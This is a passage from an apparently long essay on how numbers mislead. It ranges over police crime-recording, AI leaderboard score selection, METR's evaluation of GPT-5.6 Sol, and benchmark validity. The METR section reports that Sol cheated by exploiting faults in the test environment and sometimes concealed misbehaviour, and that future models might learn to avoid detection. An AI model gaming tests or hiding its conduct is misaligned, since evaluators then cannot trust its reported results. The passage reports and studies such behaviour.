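Commanders, however, had to answer for much smaller changes. If a precinct has 100 burglaries one year and 101 the next, recording three of the second year's burglaries as trespass turns a 1 per cent rise into a 2 per cent fall. Manipulation on this scale can decide whether a commander looks successful, even though it barely affects a twenty-year trend.

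Homicides and car thefts are also among the hardest crimes to hide. Officers have more discretion over how to record a punch in the street, and the police figures for assault look less reliable. Eterno and colleagues point out that visits to New York's emergency rooms for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while the police reported a substantial fall in assaults. Better reporting by hospitals could explain part of this rise, but the trends differ enough to justify an independent check of the police reports. Zimring can be right about the overall fall in crime even if the assault figures are poor.

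### Missing crimes in England and Wales

Unlike outsiders in New York, inspectors in England and Wales had access to police records. HMIC visited all 43 forces in 2014 and examined a national sample of 6,880 reports that should have been recorded as crimes. After weighting the results, it estimated that the police had failed to record 19 per cent of reported crimes (plus or minus 2 percentage points), or more than 800,000 a year. The share unrecorded was 33 per cent for violence and 26 per cent for sexual offences.

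HMIC's inspectors agreed with 96 per cent of the categories police gave to recorded crimes. But the police often cancelled records wrongly. The inspectors checked 3,246 cancelled records and judged that 664, including 220 rapes, should have stayed in the figures.

The way a victim's report reached the police made a large difference:

| Route | Share of crimes recorded |
|---|---|
| Call logged as an incident first | 81% |
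| Call to a specialist crime-recording centre | 98% |
| Report held on a separate system, often in a specialist department | 55% |

Recording centres mostly handled simpler and less serious crimes, so their success may not carry over to a complicated assault. But their staff recorded crimes all day and knew the recording rules, whereas frontline staff in 34 of the 43 forces had received no basic training in them.

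HMIC found little hard evidence of dishonesty. It blamed about half of the mistakes in the incident logs on poor supervision and about a fifth on ignorance of the rules. In most of the remaining cases, the police or the victim had stopped pursuing the matter, or officers had disbelieved the victim without good reason. But in HMIC's online survey, about a fifth of staff who made recording decisions reported recent pressure not to record a crime. These staff chose to take part, so they may not be typical. In one force, an assistant chief constable who was worried about the number of burglaries and robberies had e-mailed all staff telling them to investigate such reports before recording them. An instruction like this could lower the figures even if no officer considered the result a lie.

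### A check from outside the police

The Crime Survey for England and Wales gives another way to measure what the police leave out. Interviewers ask people in several thousand households what crimes they have suffered and whether they told the police. For the types of crime that both sources cover, analysts can then calculate

Recording rate = crimes the police recorded / crimes victims say they reported

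The survey misses crimes against businesses and some other offences, but no police officer decides what goes into it. Its results go back to 1981:

| Period | Recording rate | Checks on the police |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–1999 | 50–60% | No national recording standard |
| 2004 | above 90% | National standard from 2002, outside audits from 2003 |
| 2012/13 | about 70% | Outside audits ended in 2007 |
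| 2013/14 | about 81% | Public allegations of manipulation, then HMIC's inspection |

The improvement came after both a new standard and the audits, so the table cannot separate their effects. But the recording rate fell after 2007 even though the standard stayed in force, which suggests that the audits had mattered. The 2013/14 figure also nearly matches HMIC's estimate, which used a different method based on police files.

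A changing recording rate can create a false trend. If victims report 100,000 crimes every year and the police record 90 per cent of them at first but only 70 per cent later, recorded crime falls by 22 per cent. If the rate recovers to 81 per cent, recorded crime rises by 16 per cent. A chief constable who improves recording will therefore appear to have let crime rise. National figures from both sources still showed a large fall over the twenty years to 2014, so the long decline was not simply due to poor recording.

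In January 2014, before HMIC had finished its inspection, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its quality mark from police-recorded crime figures. The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* links the decision to allegations by James Patrick, a London police officer, that colleagues everywhere manipulated the figures. The government could still publish them, but without the regulator's assurance that they met its full standard. Police representatives told the BBC that recording had improved since HMIC took its sample. This was plausible because the sampled crimes all dated from November 2012 to October 2013.

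### Choosing which AI score to publish

A ranking of AI models can mislead even if nobody alters a score, because developers may choose which scores the public sees. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into Elo-style ratings. Leaving ties aside, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 per cent of the votes between them.

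*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested ten, and university laboratories tested none.

Every rating includes some luck, since it depends on which visitors happen to vote. A company that tests several versions and publishes the highest rating is therefore partly selecting for luck. If all the versions are identical and their errors follow a bell curve, statistical theory gives the average amount by which the best rating will be too high:

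| Identical versions tested | Typical error of 5 points in each rating | Typical error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to Arena's live site. The model came from Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena's *Our Response* objected that the difference was only noise because the margins of error overlapped. It was noise, which is why publishing only the higher score would have misled people.

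The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. *Our Response* says that such numbers depend on how widely the simulation's designers chose to spread the versions' scores. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that real differences between versions are not a bias, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

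Arena's figure is the better estimate of the effect of luck alone. An 11-point lead means winning only about 52 votes in 100. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model up several places when its rivals are close together. Real differences between versions can also mislead if a company picks the version Arena's voters like best and its customers want something else.

Arena also said that its policy on testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that it published scores only for models available to the public. This last point disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, who explained that a company could still test dozens of versions, publish the best and quietly withdraw the rest. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in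 after its release. Because these votes played no part in choosing the model, they should remove the part of its score that came from luck, but the public still won't learn from them how many versions did worse.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the site with a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one people could use. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit". *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which quotes him, adds that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is closer to the misclassified crimes in New York, since each score may have been correct for the model tested, but people read them all as scores for a single model.

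Luck affects the top of a ranking even when every company submits only one model and the test's questions are kept secret, because the leader is more likely than the others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 13 occasions when a new model set a record. The typical gain was 0.8 percentage points, and seven of the 13 gains were smaller than the study's estimate of how much luck had inflated the winning score.

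There is also some evidence against widespread gaming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated ability on benchmarks that leading developers report with their estimated ability on benchmarks those developers don't report. If companies were training for the reported benchmarks or reporting only their best results, their models should look stronger on those benchmarks. The study found no statistically significant sign of this. But it counted a benchmark as a likely target if any leading developer had reported a result on it even once, so many ordinary tests could have masked the effect of a few heavily gamed ones.

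### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 the way evaluators counted cheating changed a model's score by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI systems, was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. It does not show how long the model can keep running. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

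Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, h is the model's horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 10 hours should complete 91 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of 10-hour tasks and a third of 20-hour tasks.

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR normally treats such attempts as failures, but it also calculated Sol's result with them left out and with them counted as successes.

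Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 10 hours. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. In the table below, the first two results columns apply the simple curve to this example, and the last gives METR's estimates for Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 3 of 10 | 4 hours | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5–40) |
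| Leave out | 3 of 6 | 10 hours | 71 hours (13–11,400) |
| Count as success | 7 of 10 | 23 hours | more than 270 hours |

Each way of handling the cheating has a flaw. The lowest estimate is based on the assumption that the model could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, and the highest includes credit for work it may not have done. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models.

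METR depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, although METR said the review did not change its conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. HMIC, by contrast, had a legal duty to inspect police forces and published a separate report on each one.

### False records and faulty rules

A police officer who lists a stolen handbag as lost property makes a false statement. The recording rule is sound, and an auditor can show that the entry is wrong by calling the victim. When people write a faulty scoring rule and an AI system satisfies it, the log entry may be true, because the system's output did meet the condition that the program checked. An auditor who only compares the score with the log will find nothing wrong, so someone has to examine how the system reached its result.

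The remedies also differ. Audits can deter officers who know the rules and fear being caught, and training can help those who don't know them. Evaluators who find a faulty scoring rule can correct it and rerun the test, which police cannot do with last year's crimes. But the AI system may then exploit another fault that the evaluators haven't noticed.

The difference is not always clear. Some of what METR calls cheating breaks an explicit instruction in the task that the scoring program fails to enforce. METR also reported that Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour. A system's false account of its own work resembles the officer's false entry, whether or not the system can intend to deceive.

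Concealment also makes later results harder to interpret. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating, like a fall in recorded crime, can mean that less happened or that less was recorded. The English inspectors could check police records against a household survey, but AI evaluators have no equivalent count from outside the test.

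## Why numbers outweigh descriptions

People often keep using a number even when they have good reason to doubt it, as officials in Washington did with the body count. They do so partly because of how individuals make choices and partly because of how organisations deal with people who do not trust them.

### Choosing between a number and a description

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give a feature more weight when they see it as a number. Its 21 experiments had more than 23,000 participants, most of whom chose between two options that were each better in one respect. In one experiment, 1,000 participants chose between a hotel that cost $100 a night and had a rating of 3 and one that cost $400 and had a rating of 5. Half saw the price as a number and the rating as a row of stars. The other half saw the rating as a number and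 the price as a row of cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so they could work out what each symbol was worth.

When the rating was the number, 51.6 per cent chose the expensive hotel, but when the price was the number, only 33.0 per cent did. Chang and colleagues call this "quantification fixation". It is quantification bias in a form that researchers can measure, and it appeared in very different choices:

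| Option | Chosen when its strength was the number | Chosen when its weakness was the number | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Conference site with better connections | 78.0% | 60.8% | 17.2 |
| Employee more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
| Worker with the better mathematics score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
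| Charity with better accountability, in-person sample | 56.7% | 41.4% | 15.3 |
| Same charity, national US sample | 56.0% | 25.9% | 30.1 |

A difference of 18.6 points means that changing the format would change the choice of hotel for at least about 19 people in every 100, while up to about 81 might pick the same hotel either way.

The experiment on promoting an employee shows more clearly what causes the shift. Participants compared two software engineers, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. They also had a key that gave the numerical meaning of each verbal description. For example, "almost certain" meant 95 per cent. When both likelihoods were in words, 32.7 per cent chose the engineer more likely to advance, and when both were numbers, 27.9 per cent did. The difference was not statistically significant. The large shifts came when one likelihood was a number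 and the other was in words. The invented school district faces this mix when it compares an arithmetic average with an inspector's written report, as does a company with a benchmark score for an AI model and a written account of how the model behaved in a trial.

Favouring the number can also cost money. In another experiment, participants hired one of two workers and earned five cents for each trivia question that worker had answered correctly. They could see how both workers had done in a mathematics game and in a game about judging angles. The mathematics results were the better guide to trivia performance. Participants earned an average of 28 cents when the mathematics results were given as numbers and 26 cents when the angles results were. The bias therefore does less harm when the more useful information is given as a number, but organisations often choose what to count for convenience.

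### Ease of comparison

Chang and colleagues think numbers gain this advantage mainly because they are easy to compare. Anyone can see that 75 is 50 more than 25, but judging the gap between "good" and "fair" takes some thought. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a park, one that offered more benefit to the community and one that was more efficient. Some saw simple scores, such as 75/100 and 25/100. Others saw 51/68 and 23/92, which have the same values but are awkward to read.

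With simple scores, support for the more beneficial park was 75.0 per cent when efficiency was given as a number and 84.1 per cent when benefit was. With awkward scores, support instead fell from 78.4 to 72.7 per cent.

Skill with numbers does not seem to protect people from this bias. In the national sample, scores on a short test of numerical skill made no detectable difference. Participants who said they were comfortable with numbers showed a stronger bias, by about 10 percentage points for each extra point on a six-point comfort scale. An analyst who likes working with figures may therefore be more at risk than a colleague who avoids them.

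These experiments are limited because most participants were online workers who earned about 32 cents for a two-minute survey, and many of the choices were hypothetical. Chang and colleagues also advertised a vote on social media to decide which of two charities would receive $1,000, but only 236 people took part. The difference was 12.7 points in the expected direction and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The descriptions were also designed to contain the same information as the numbers, whereas an inspector's report can explain why children are struggling. People might therefore give the report more weight against a test score than they give a row of stars against a price.

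Participants also had no reason to think the numbers were wrong, so the experiments cannot show directly why people keep a number they doubt. One possible reason is that numbers are easier to compare than words, and doubts about a number usually come in words. An officer may say that a body count of 250 "includes some villagers", but nobody knows how many to subtract, so 250 stays in the report.

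### When the measure becomes the goal

Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for when managers come to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Suppose a company uses a survey to track customer loyalty. At first, a manager asks what would make customers stay and uses the survey to check whether it worked. A few years later, she asks only how to raise the score, and she is pleased when it rises because staff have begged customers to give them a ten. She now thinks of the score as loyalty itself, so she isn't trying to cheat. One way to detect this would be to offer her a change that would keep more customers without changing the score. If she sees no point in it, she has probably replaced the goal with the measure.

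Quantification fixation can occur without confusing the measure with the goal. In a restaurant version of the experiment, Chang and colleagues asked participants whether cost or travel time mattered more. About three-quarters said cost, regardless of which one was shown as a number. The format changed their choices but not their stated priorities. A manager who thinks the survey score is loyalty is harder to correct, because evidence that the score is a poor guide to loyalty means little to her. Her mistake is close to Yankelovich's fourth step, since she no longer considers whatever the survey leaves out to be part of loyalty.

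### Porter and the Army engineers

The historian of science Theodore Porter offered a political explanation in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), arguing that experts adopt rigid, impersonal rules when outsiders do not trust their judgment. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Triple Canopy, he said that experts left to themselves would apply their knowledge flexibly and make exceptions where necessary. Doctors could do this until recently because people accepted their authority. Accountants and public engineers often could not, so they bound themselves to rules even stricter than those natural scientists normally follow.

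One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, canals and flood defences. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, and it had little need for standard methods, according to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Around 1940, powerful opponents such as railroads and utility companies began to challenge its economic figures. Standard rules for comparing costs and benefits gave the Corps a way to show that it chose projects fairly. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* (Porter, 2007) adds that engineers practised this kind of analysis before economists became involved.

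An invented case shows what such a rule can do. The Corps plans a canal that will cost $1 million a year and says it will save shippers $1.2 million. A railroad that would lose freight to the canal puts the saving at only $900,000. Without an agreed method, Congress has to decide whose word to take. If a rule defines the saving as the tons shipped multiplied by the difference in freight rates, the two sides can see that they disagree only about, say, the number of tons. The rule also helps the Corps answer the charge that it favoured the canal to please a local politician. But if the canal would flood a valley that people love and the rule has no entry for that loss, the calculation treats it as zero.

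This helps explain why an organisation might keep a number it doubts. An engineer may be convinced that the rule undervalues a particular canal, but if the Corps makes an exception, every opponent can demand one too. In his IAI essay *Trust in Numbers*, Porter describes trust in numbers as a more or less conscious decision to set complications aside. People can make that decision while knowing that the complications are real. He also thinks such methods are very hard to abandon once in place.

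Experts who trust each other have less need of numbers. Porter's book ends with high-energy physicists, who work in a small community and rely heavily on what they know about one another. This case makes his explanation easier to test, because it predicts that a close-knit field with generous patrons will manage without standard measures until those patrons lose confidence.

### Metrics in wars without obvious progress

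Military history offers some support for Porter's view. In their study for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, Mushen and Schroden found that demand for formal measures of progress rises when progress is not obvious. During the Cold War, the American military mostly compared its forces with those of the Soviet Union, and there was almost no demand for assessments of operations. In Iraq, demand fell as violence dropped sharply in 2007. The war in Afghanistan lasted longer and produced less visible progress, and successive commanders kept changing how they assessed it.

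A commander does not need figures to prove that his troops have taken a city, but if he says that villagers are slowly coming to trust the government, sceptics in Washington will want evidence. Mushen and Schroden note that by the time of these wars, audiences were so used to seeing claims backed by figures that a commander's judgment was no longer enough. Demand for figures is strongest when a war's aims are vague, which is also when it is hardest to know what to count. By 2010, people often described Afghanistan as "data rich, but knowledge poor".

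A commander also has two audiences. His staff need accurate information to plan with and tend to be sceptical of assessments. Politicians decide whether to keep supporting the war, and some commanders gave them figures chosen to fit an optimistic message. The same headquarters can therefore distrust a number when planning and still use it in a briefing to Congress. Mushen and Schroden's history covers only a few wars and doesn't measure demand precisely, so other influences, such as a war's unpopularity at home, may also have mattered.

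### How AI research came to rely on shared tests

Early AI research had the trusting patron that Porter's argument requires. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, gave a few leading researchers large grants with few conditions. In 1963 it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million, more than $20 million in today's money. Researchers were supposed to explain how their work would help the military, but they knew so little about this that DARPA's staff wrote the explanations for them.

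In the 1980s, many of DARPA's programme managers lacked the technical knowledge to judge the work they paid for. Grant holders had an unspoken agreement not to embarrass each other in front of the managers. According to an official history that Koch and Peterson quote, managers therefore relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" when researchers presented their results. They also watched how other grant holders reacted.

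Participants in an oral history of language research, *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), remember the same period as one of "patient money". Researchers showed small demonstrations, which colleagues judged by how astonishing they were. The field was so small that everyone at a conference knew each other.

This confidence did not last. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules specialists had written by hand. These systems worked on narrow problems but failed badly on broader ones, and by the late 1980s funding had collapsed. Speech recognition had lost credibility even earlier. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

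In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a new way to fund speech research. Teams would compete to transcribe recordings they had never heard before, and the most accurate would win the grant. All of them would have to share their methods. This arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework, and it had three main parts:

| Part | What it meant for speech | What it prevented |
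|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Every team worked on the same recordings | Reporting results on unusually easy speech |
| Held-out test | The final recordings were new to the teams | Memorising the answers |
| Automatic scoring | A program compared each transcript with the correct one | Judging a system by its presenter's confidence |

In its simplest form, the score is

Accuracy = words transcribed correctly / words spoken

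If a speaker says "do not fire" and the system hears "do now fire", it gets two of the three words right. It gets the same score for hearing "to not fire", a much less dangerous mistake. Koch and Peterson report that people at the time acknowledged that the measure was crude and that it ignored how some words matter more than others.

Another DARPA manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a system based on hand-written rules. The company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, which uses probabilities learned from recorded speech to find the most likely sequence of words. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. The next year, when five more teams took part, the statistical approach won decisively.

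*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, traces the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and says they became popular only in the late 1980s. DARPA did not invent them, but it attached money to them by making a result on a shared test the way to win a grant.

### Does Porter's explanation fit?

The timing fits well, since DARPA relied on informal judgment for more than twenty years while it trusted the leading researchers, and turned to a formal test after the field had lost its reputation. Sears was also in much the same position as the Army engineers. People inside DARPA saw speech recognition as a risky investment, and he needed figures to show his own agency what it was getting for its money.

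The Corps adopted stricter rules to protect its own decisions, whereas the speech researchers' funder imposed the test on them. According to the linguist Mark Liberman, one researcher complained that it was "like being in first grade again". They accepted it partly because little other funding was available.

Distrust also doesn't fully explain how benchmarks spread. Some participants in the *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* interviews thought the field had grown too large for people to follow its progress through friends and colleagues. This explanation is compatible with Porter's account of the physicists, but it doesn't require researchers to have lost trust in each other.

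Researchers also found the tests useful for their own work. The 1987 and 1988 contests helped settle an argument between rules and statistics that years of debate had not, and computer science conferences began to hold contests without DARPA's involvement. Later, the systems became harder to judge in any other way. An expert could read the rules in an expert system and say which were foolish, but nobody can do this with millions of learned numerical values. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of Koch and Peterson's argument, describes benchmarking and deep learning, the use of large neural networks, as reinforcing each other. Benchmarks rewarded these networks for their accuracy, and researchers relied more on benchmarks because the networks' workings were so obscure.

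Porter's explanation therefore accounts better for why DARPA's tests began than for why they lasted. Well-funded companies and researchers who trusted each other would still have had reasons to keep them.

### The case for numbers

The statistician David Donoho has made perhaps the best-known defence of this way of working. His idea of "frictionless reproducibility", as summarised in *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), combines shared data, shared code and open competition. Suppose one laboratory reports 90 per cent accuracy on recordings made in a quiet studio, and another reports 85 per cent on telephone calls. Nobody can tell which system is better. If both laboratories use the same recordings and publish their code, a third can repeat the results in an afternoon, find out which part of the better system made the difference, and build on it.

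Lotfi and colleagues call these benefits "real and valuable". Their view carries some weight because their paper criticises the dominance of benchmarks for discouraging work that does not raise a score. However, repeating a result only confirms that a system scored 90 per cent, and a buyer also needs to know whether the test measures anything they care about.

A shared test also makes favouritism harder. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, one of the favoured researchers, recalled that DARPA's grants depended on belonging to an "in" group that included the students of a few famous professors. Under that system, a company with an unfashionable method had little chance of persuading the field's leaders that they were wrong. In the speech contests, it only had to transcribe more words, though it still needed an invitation from DARPA. Numbers also help people with less expertise. An interview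 on benchmarking published by AIhub suggests that only about five graduate students may be able to assess a particular paper in detail, while many more people can understand its score.

Porter makes a similar argument about public services. He told Triple Canopy that he would not want a welfare system in which a few officials gave out money according to their own sense of who needed it. They might favour people close to them without meaning any harm, and people they saw as different would do worst. A fixed rule can be unfair to someone whose situation its writers did not foresee, but it gives that person something to appeal to. Even critics of measurement often concede that it has advantages. *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015), an essay against the culture of metrics, accepts that decisions based on standardised measurement are often better than those based on personal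 experience and expertise.

A lack of numbers can also protect people in charge. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, contrasts open, quantitative American regulation with the British habit of settling matters privately between officials and industry. It partly blames the British approach for the "mad cow" epidemic, during which a complacent government failed to build a database of affected herds. Without that record, a farmer or journalist who suspected that the disease was spreading had little evidence to challenge an official's reassurance.

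In Vietnam, too, the most effective criticism of the body count came from people with other numbers. Enthoven's analysts used records of who had started each fight. Schroden later helped a Marine headquarters in western Iraq use a similar measure. Mushen and Schroden report that the headquarters believed the insurgents' main advantage was choosing when to fight, so it compared the number of attacks the Americans and their allies started with the number the insurgents started. The data were imperfect, but commanders found the ratio useful because it tested a specific idea about how to win.

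Outsiders can use numbers this way only if they can examine how they were produced, which New York's police department made very difficult. If an AI benchmark is public, anyone can repeat a result, but developers can train their models on the questions. If it is private, like some of those Artificial Analysis uses, a buyer who doubts a score has to trust the company that reports it.

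## What AI benchmarks count and what they leave out

DARPA's speech contests scored systems on the share of words they transcribed correctly, partly because a program could calculate it. Language models can now attempt much more varied work, most of which has no equivalent of a correct transcript to check the output against, so benchmark builders must choose which part of the work to score. By Yankelovich's standard, that choice is not a mistake in itself. Whether it leads to the fallacy depends on how they and the people who read the scores treat the parts left unscored.

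### Step one: tasks that are easy to mark

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers make this choice. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, screened these and kept 522. Twenty-nine specialists then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

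For each article, one reviewer recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored answers and what its makers claimed. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning through word problems. A program checks whether each final answer exactly matches the stored one.

A second reviewer also coded 46 of the articles. Agreement between the two averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing about 76 per cent of the time, so the shares below are approximate:

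| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Scores answers only by exact match | 40.7% |
| Uses human ratings for at least some answers | 13.0% |
| Sets complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Does not define what it measures | 21.8% |
| Takes all its tasks from whatever data were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Takes some of its tasks that way | a further 27.0% |
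| Offers no evidence that it measures what it claims to | 46.6% |
| Compares models without a statistical test or estimate of uncertainty | 84.0% |

The first four rows concern Yankelovich's first step. Exact matching suits tasks with one right answer, such as sums. But cost probably explains much of its popularity. Bean and colleagues point out that free-text answers are more realistic than multiple choice but cost more to mark.

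### What two kinds of score leave out

Multiple choice is the cheapest common benchmark format, but guessing inflates its scores. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 40, it will score about 70. The score also doesn't show why a model got a question wrong. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the question asks which of them is strong. The correct option is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the man may be relying on a stereotype, or it may be bad at noticing when a text doesn't contain the answer.

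Code marked by tests is a richer format, because the model has to produce something that works. But a program can pass every test and still be faulty. For example, a task might ask for a function to remove repeated customers from a mailing list, and a model might write one that treats two entries as the same customer if the names match. The function passes if none of the test lists contains two people with the same name, but when a company uses it, it deletes customers who share a name with someone earlier on the list.

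| What the score leaves out | Multiple choice | Code marked by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time | Faulty code passes if no test reaches the fault |
| Quality of the work behind the result | Sound and unsound reasoning earn the same mark | Clear code and code that nobody can safely change earn the same mark |
| Seriousness of a mistake | A harmless wrong answer and a dangerous one both score zero | A misplaced comma in the output and a lost customer record both fail |
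| Good work that the test's makers did not expect | A better answer than any of the options earns nothing | A correct solution may fail if it does the job in an unexpected way |
| Whether the request made sense | The model cannot ask for missing information | The tests usually take the request as given |

Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. An added test with two John Smiths would catch the faulty program, and a time limit would catch one that is too slow. Unclear code is much harder to catch with a test. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, so a gap in the tests can affect what a model learns as well as its score.

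### Step two: gaps and doubtful labels

People can take the second step without deciding to neglect anything. About 39 per cent of the benchmarks in the review used convenience sampling, drawing at least some of their tasks from data that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from these questions leaves out awkward numbers, though its makers may never have thought about them. An engineer could learn little from a high score about how the model handles the figures in a real project.

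The other half of the second step is to give an arbitrary number to something hard to measure. An AI benchmark's score is seldom arbitrary, because anyone can count correct answers, but the label for what the score measures is often doubtful. More than a fifth of the benchmarks did not define the ability they claimed to measure, and nearly half of those that did used a contested definition, as often happens with words such as "harmlessness". Only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

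The lack of statistical tests is a different fault, because it affects how far a reader can trust a comparison even if the benchmark covers everything that matters. If one model gets 70 per cent of 200 questions right and another gets 74 per cent, the difference is eight questions. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 13 percentage points, so the second model may be no better.

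Desai and colleagues tested the labels directly. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in a similar order, and the two orders should resemble each other more than either resembles the order on a benchmark for something else. The study ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 concerned capabilities and 39 concerned safety. It compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which for rankings without ties is

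ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and each d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If four models rank first, second, third and fourth on one benchmark and second, first, fourth and third on another, the correlation is 0.6.

Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed, after excluding eight benchmarks that separated the models too little or ranked them unreliably. Many correlations within the categories of bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content were close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks agreed much better, but reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed about as well across the two categories as within them. A buyer may therefore learn little more from separate reasoning and knowledge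 scores than from a single score.

A benchmark's format, meaning how it collects and marks answers, also mattered. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared label did. The effect was strongest for benchmarks that use another language model to judge answers.

The accuracy score from BBQ, the benchmark with the gym question, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). This score is often the only bias result that companies publish when they release a model. A buyer who reads it as a measure of fairness may be looking mostly at how well the model reasons. Yankelovich's description of the second step as "artificial and misleading" seems to fit that use of the score.

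A benchmark can agree weakly with others and still be sound, and Desai and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Doctors rate newborns with the Apgar score, which adds five signs that need not rise and fall together. Safety may be similar, since a model can refuse to help a poisoner and still stereotype women. But weak agreement also means that one safety benchmark cannot stand in for the others. Convenience limited the study's own selection, because it excluded benchmarks that needed human markers or involved more than one exchange with the model, to keep scoring automatic and computing costs down.

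Researchers sometimes notice a gap in their benchmarks and fill it. A model can get a perfect score on a test of refusing dangerous requests by refusing everything, including a question about how to kill weeds. Benchmark makers responded with tests of over-refusal, which count the harmless requests a model refuses. Models that ranked high on one kind of test strongly tended to rank low on the other, so a buyer who saw only the results for dangerous requests would often have preferred the less helpful model.

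### Film ratings and new materials

Researchers in two fields have accused their own colleagues of the McNamara fallacy by name. The earlier case concerns recommender systems, which choose the films, songs or products that a website shows each visitor. In a typical experiment, researchers take a stored table of users' ratings, hide some of them and have an algorithm predict the hidden ones. A common score is the root mean squared error:

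RMSE = √(((p₁ − r₁)² + … + (pₙ − rₙ)²) / n)

Each r is a hidden rating and each p is the prediction for it. If the hidden ratings are 4, 2 and 5 and the predictions are 3.5, 3 and 4.5, the error is about 0.71. A lower figure is better.

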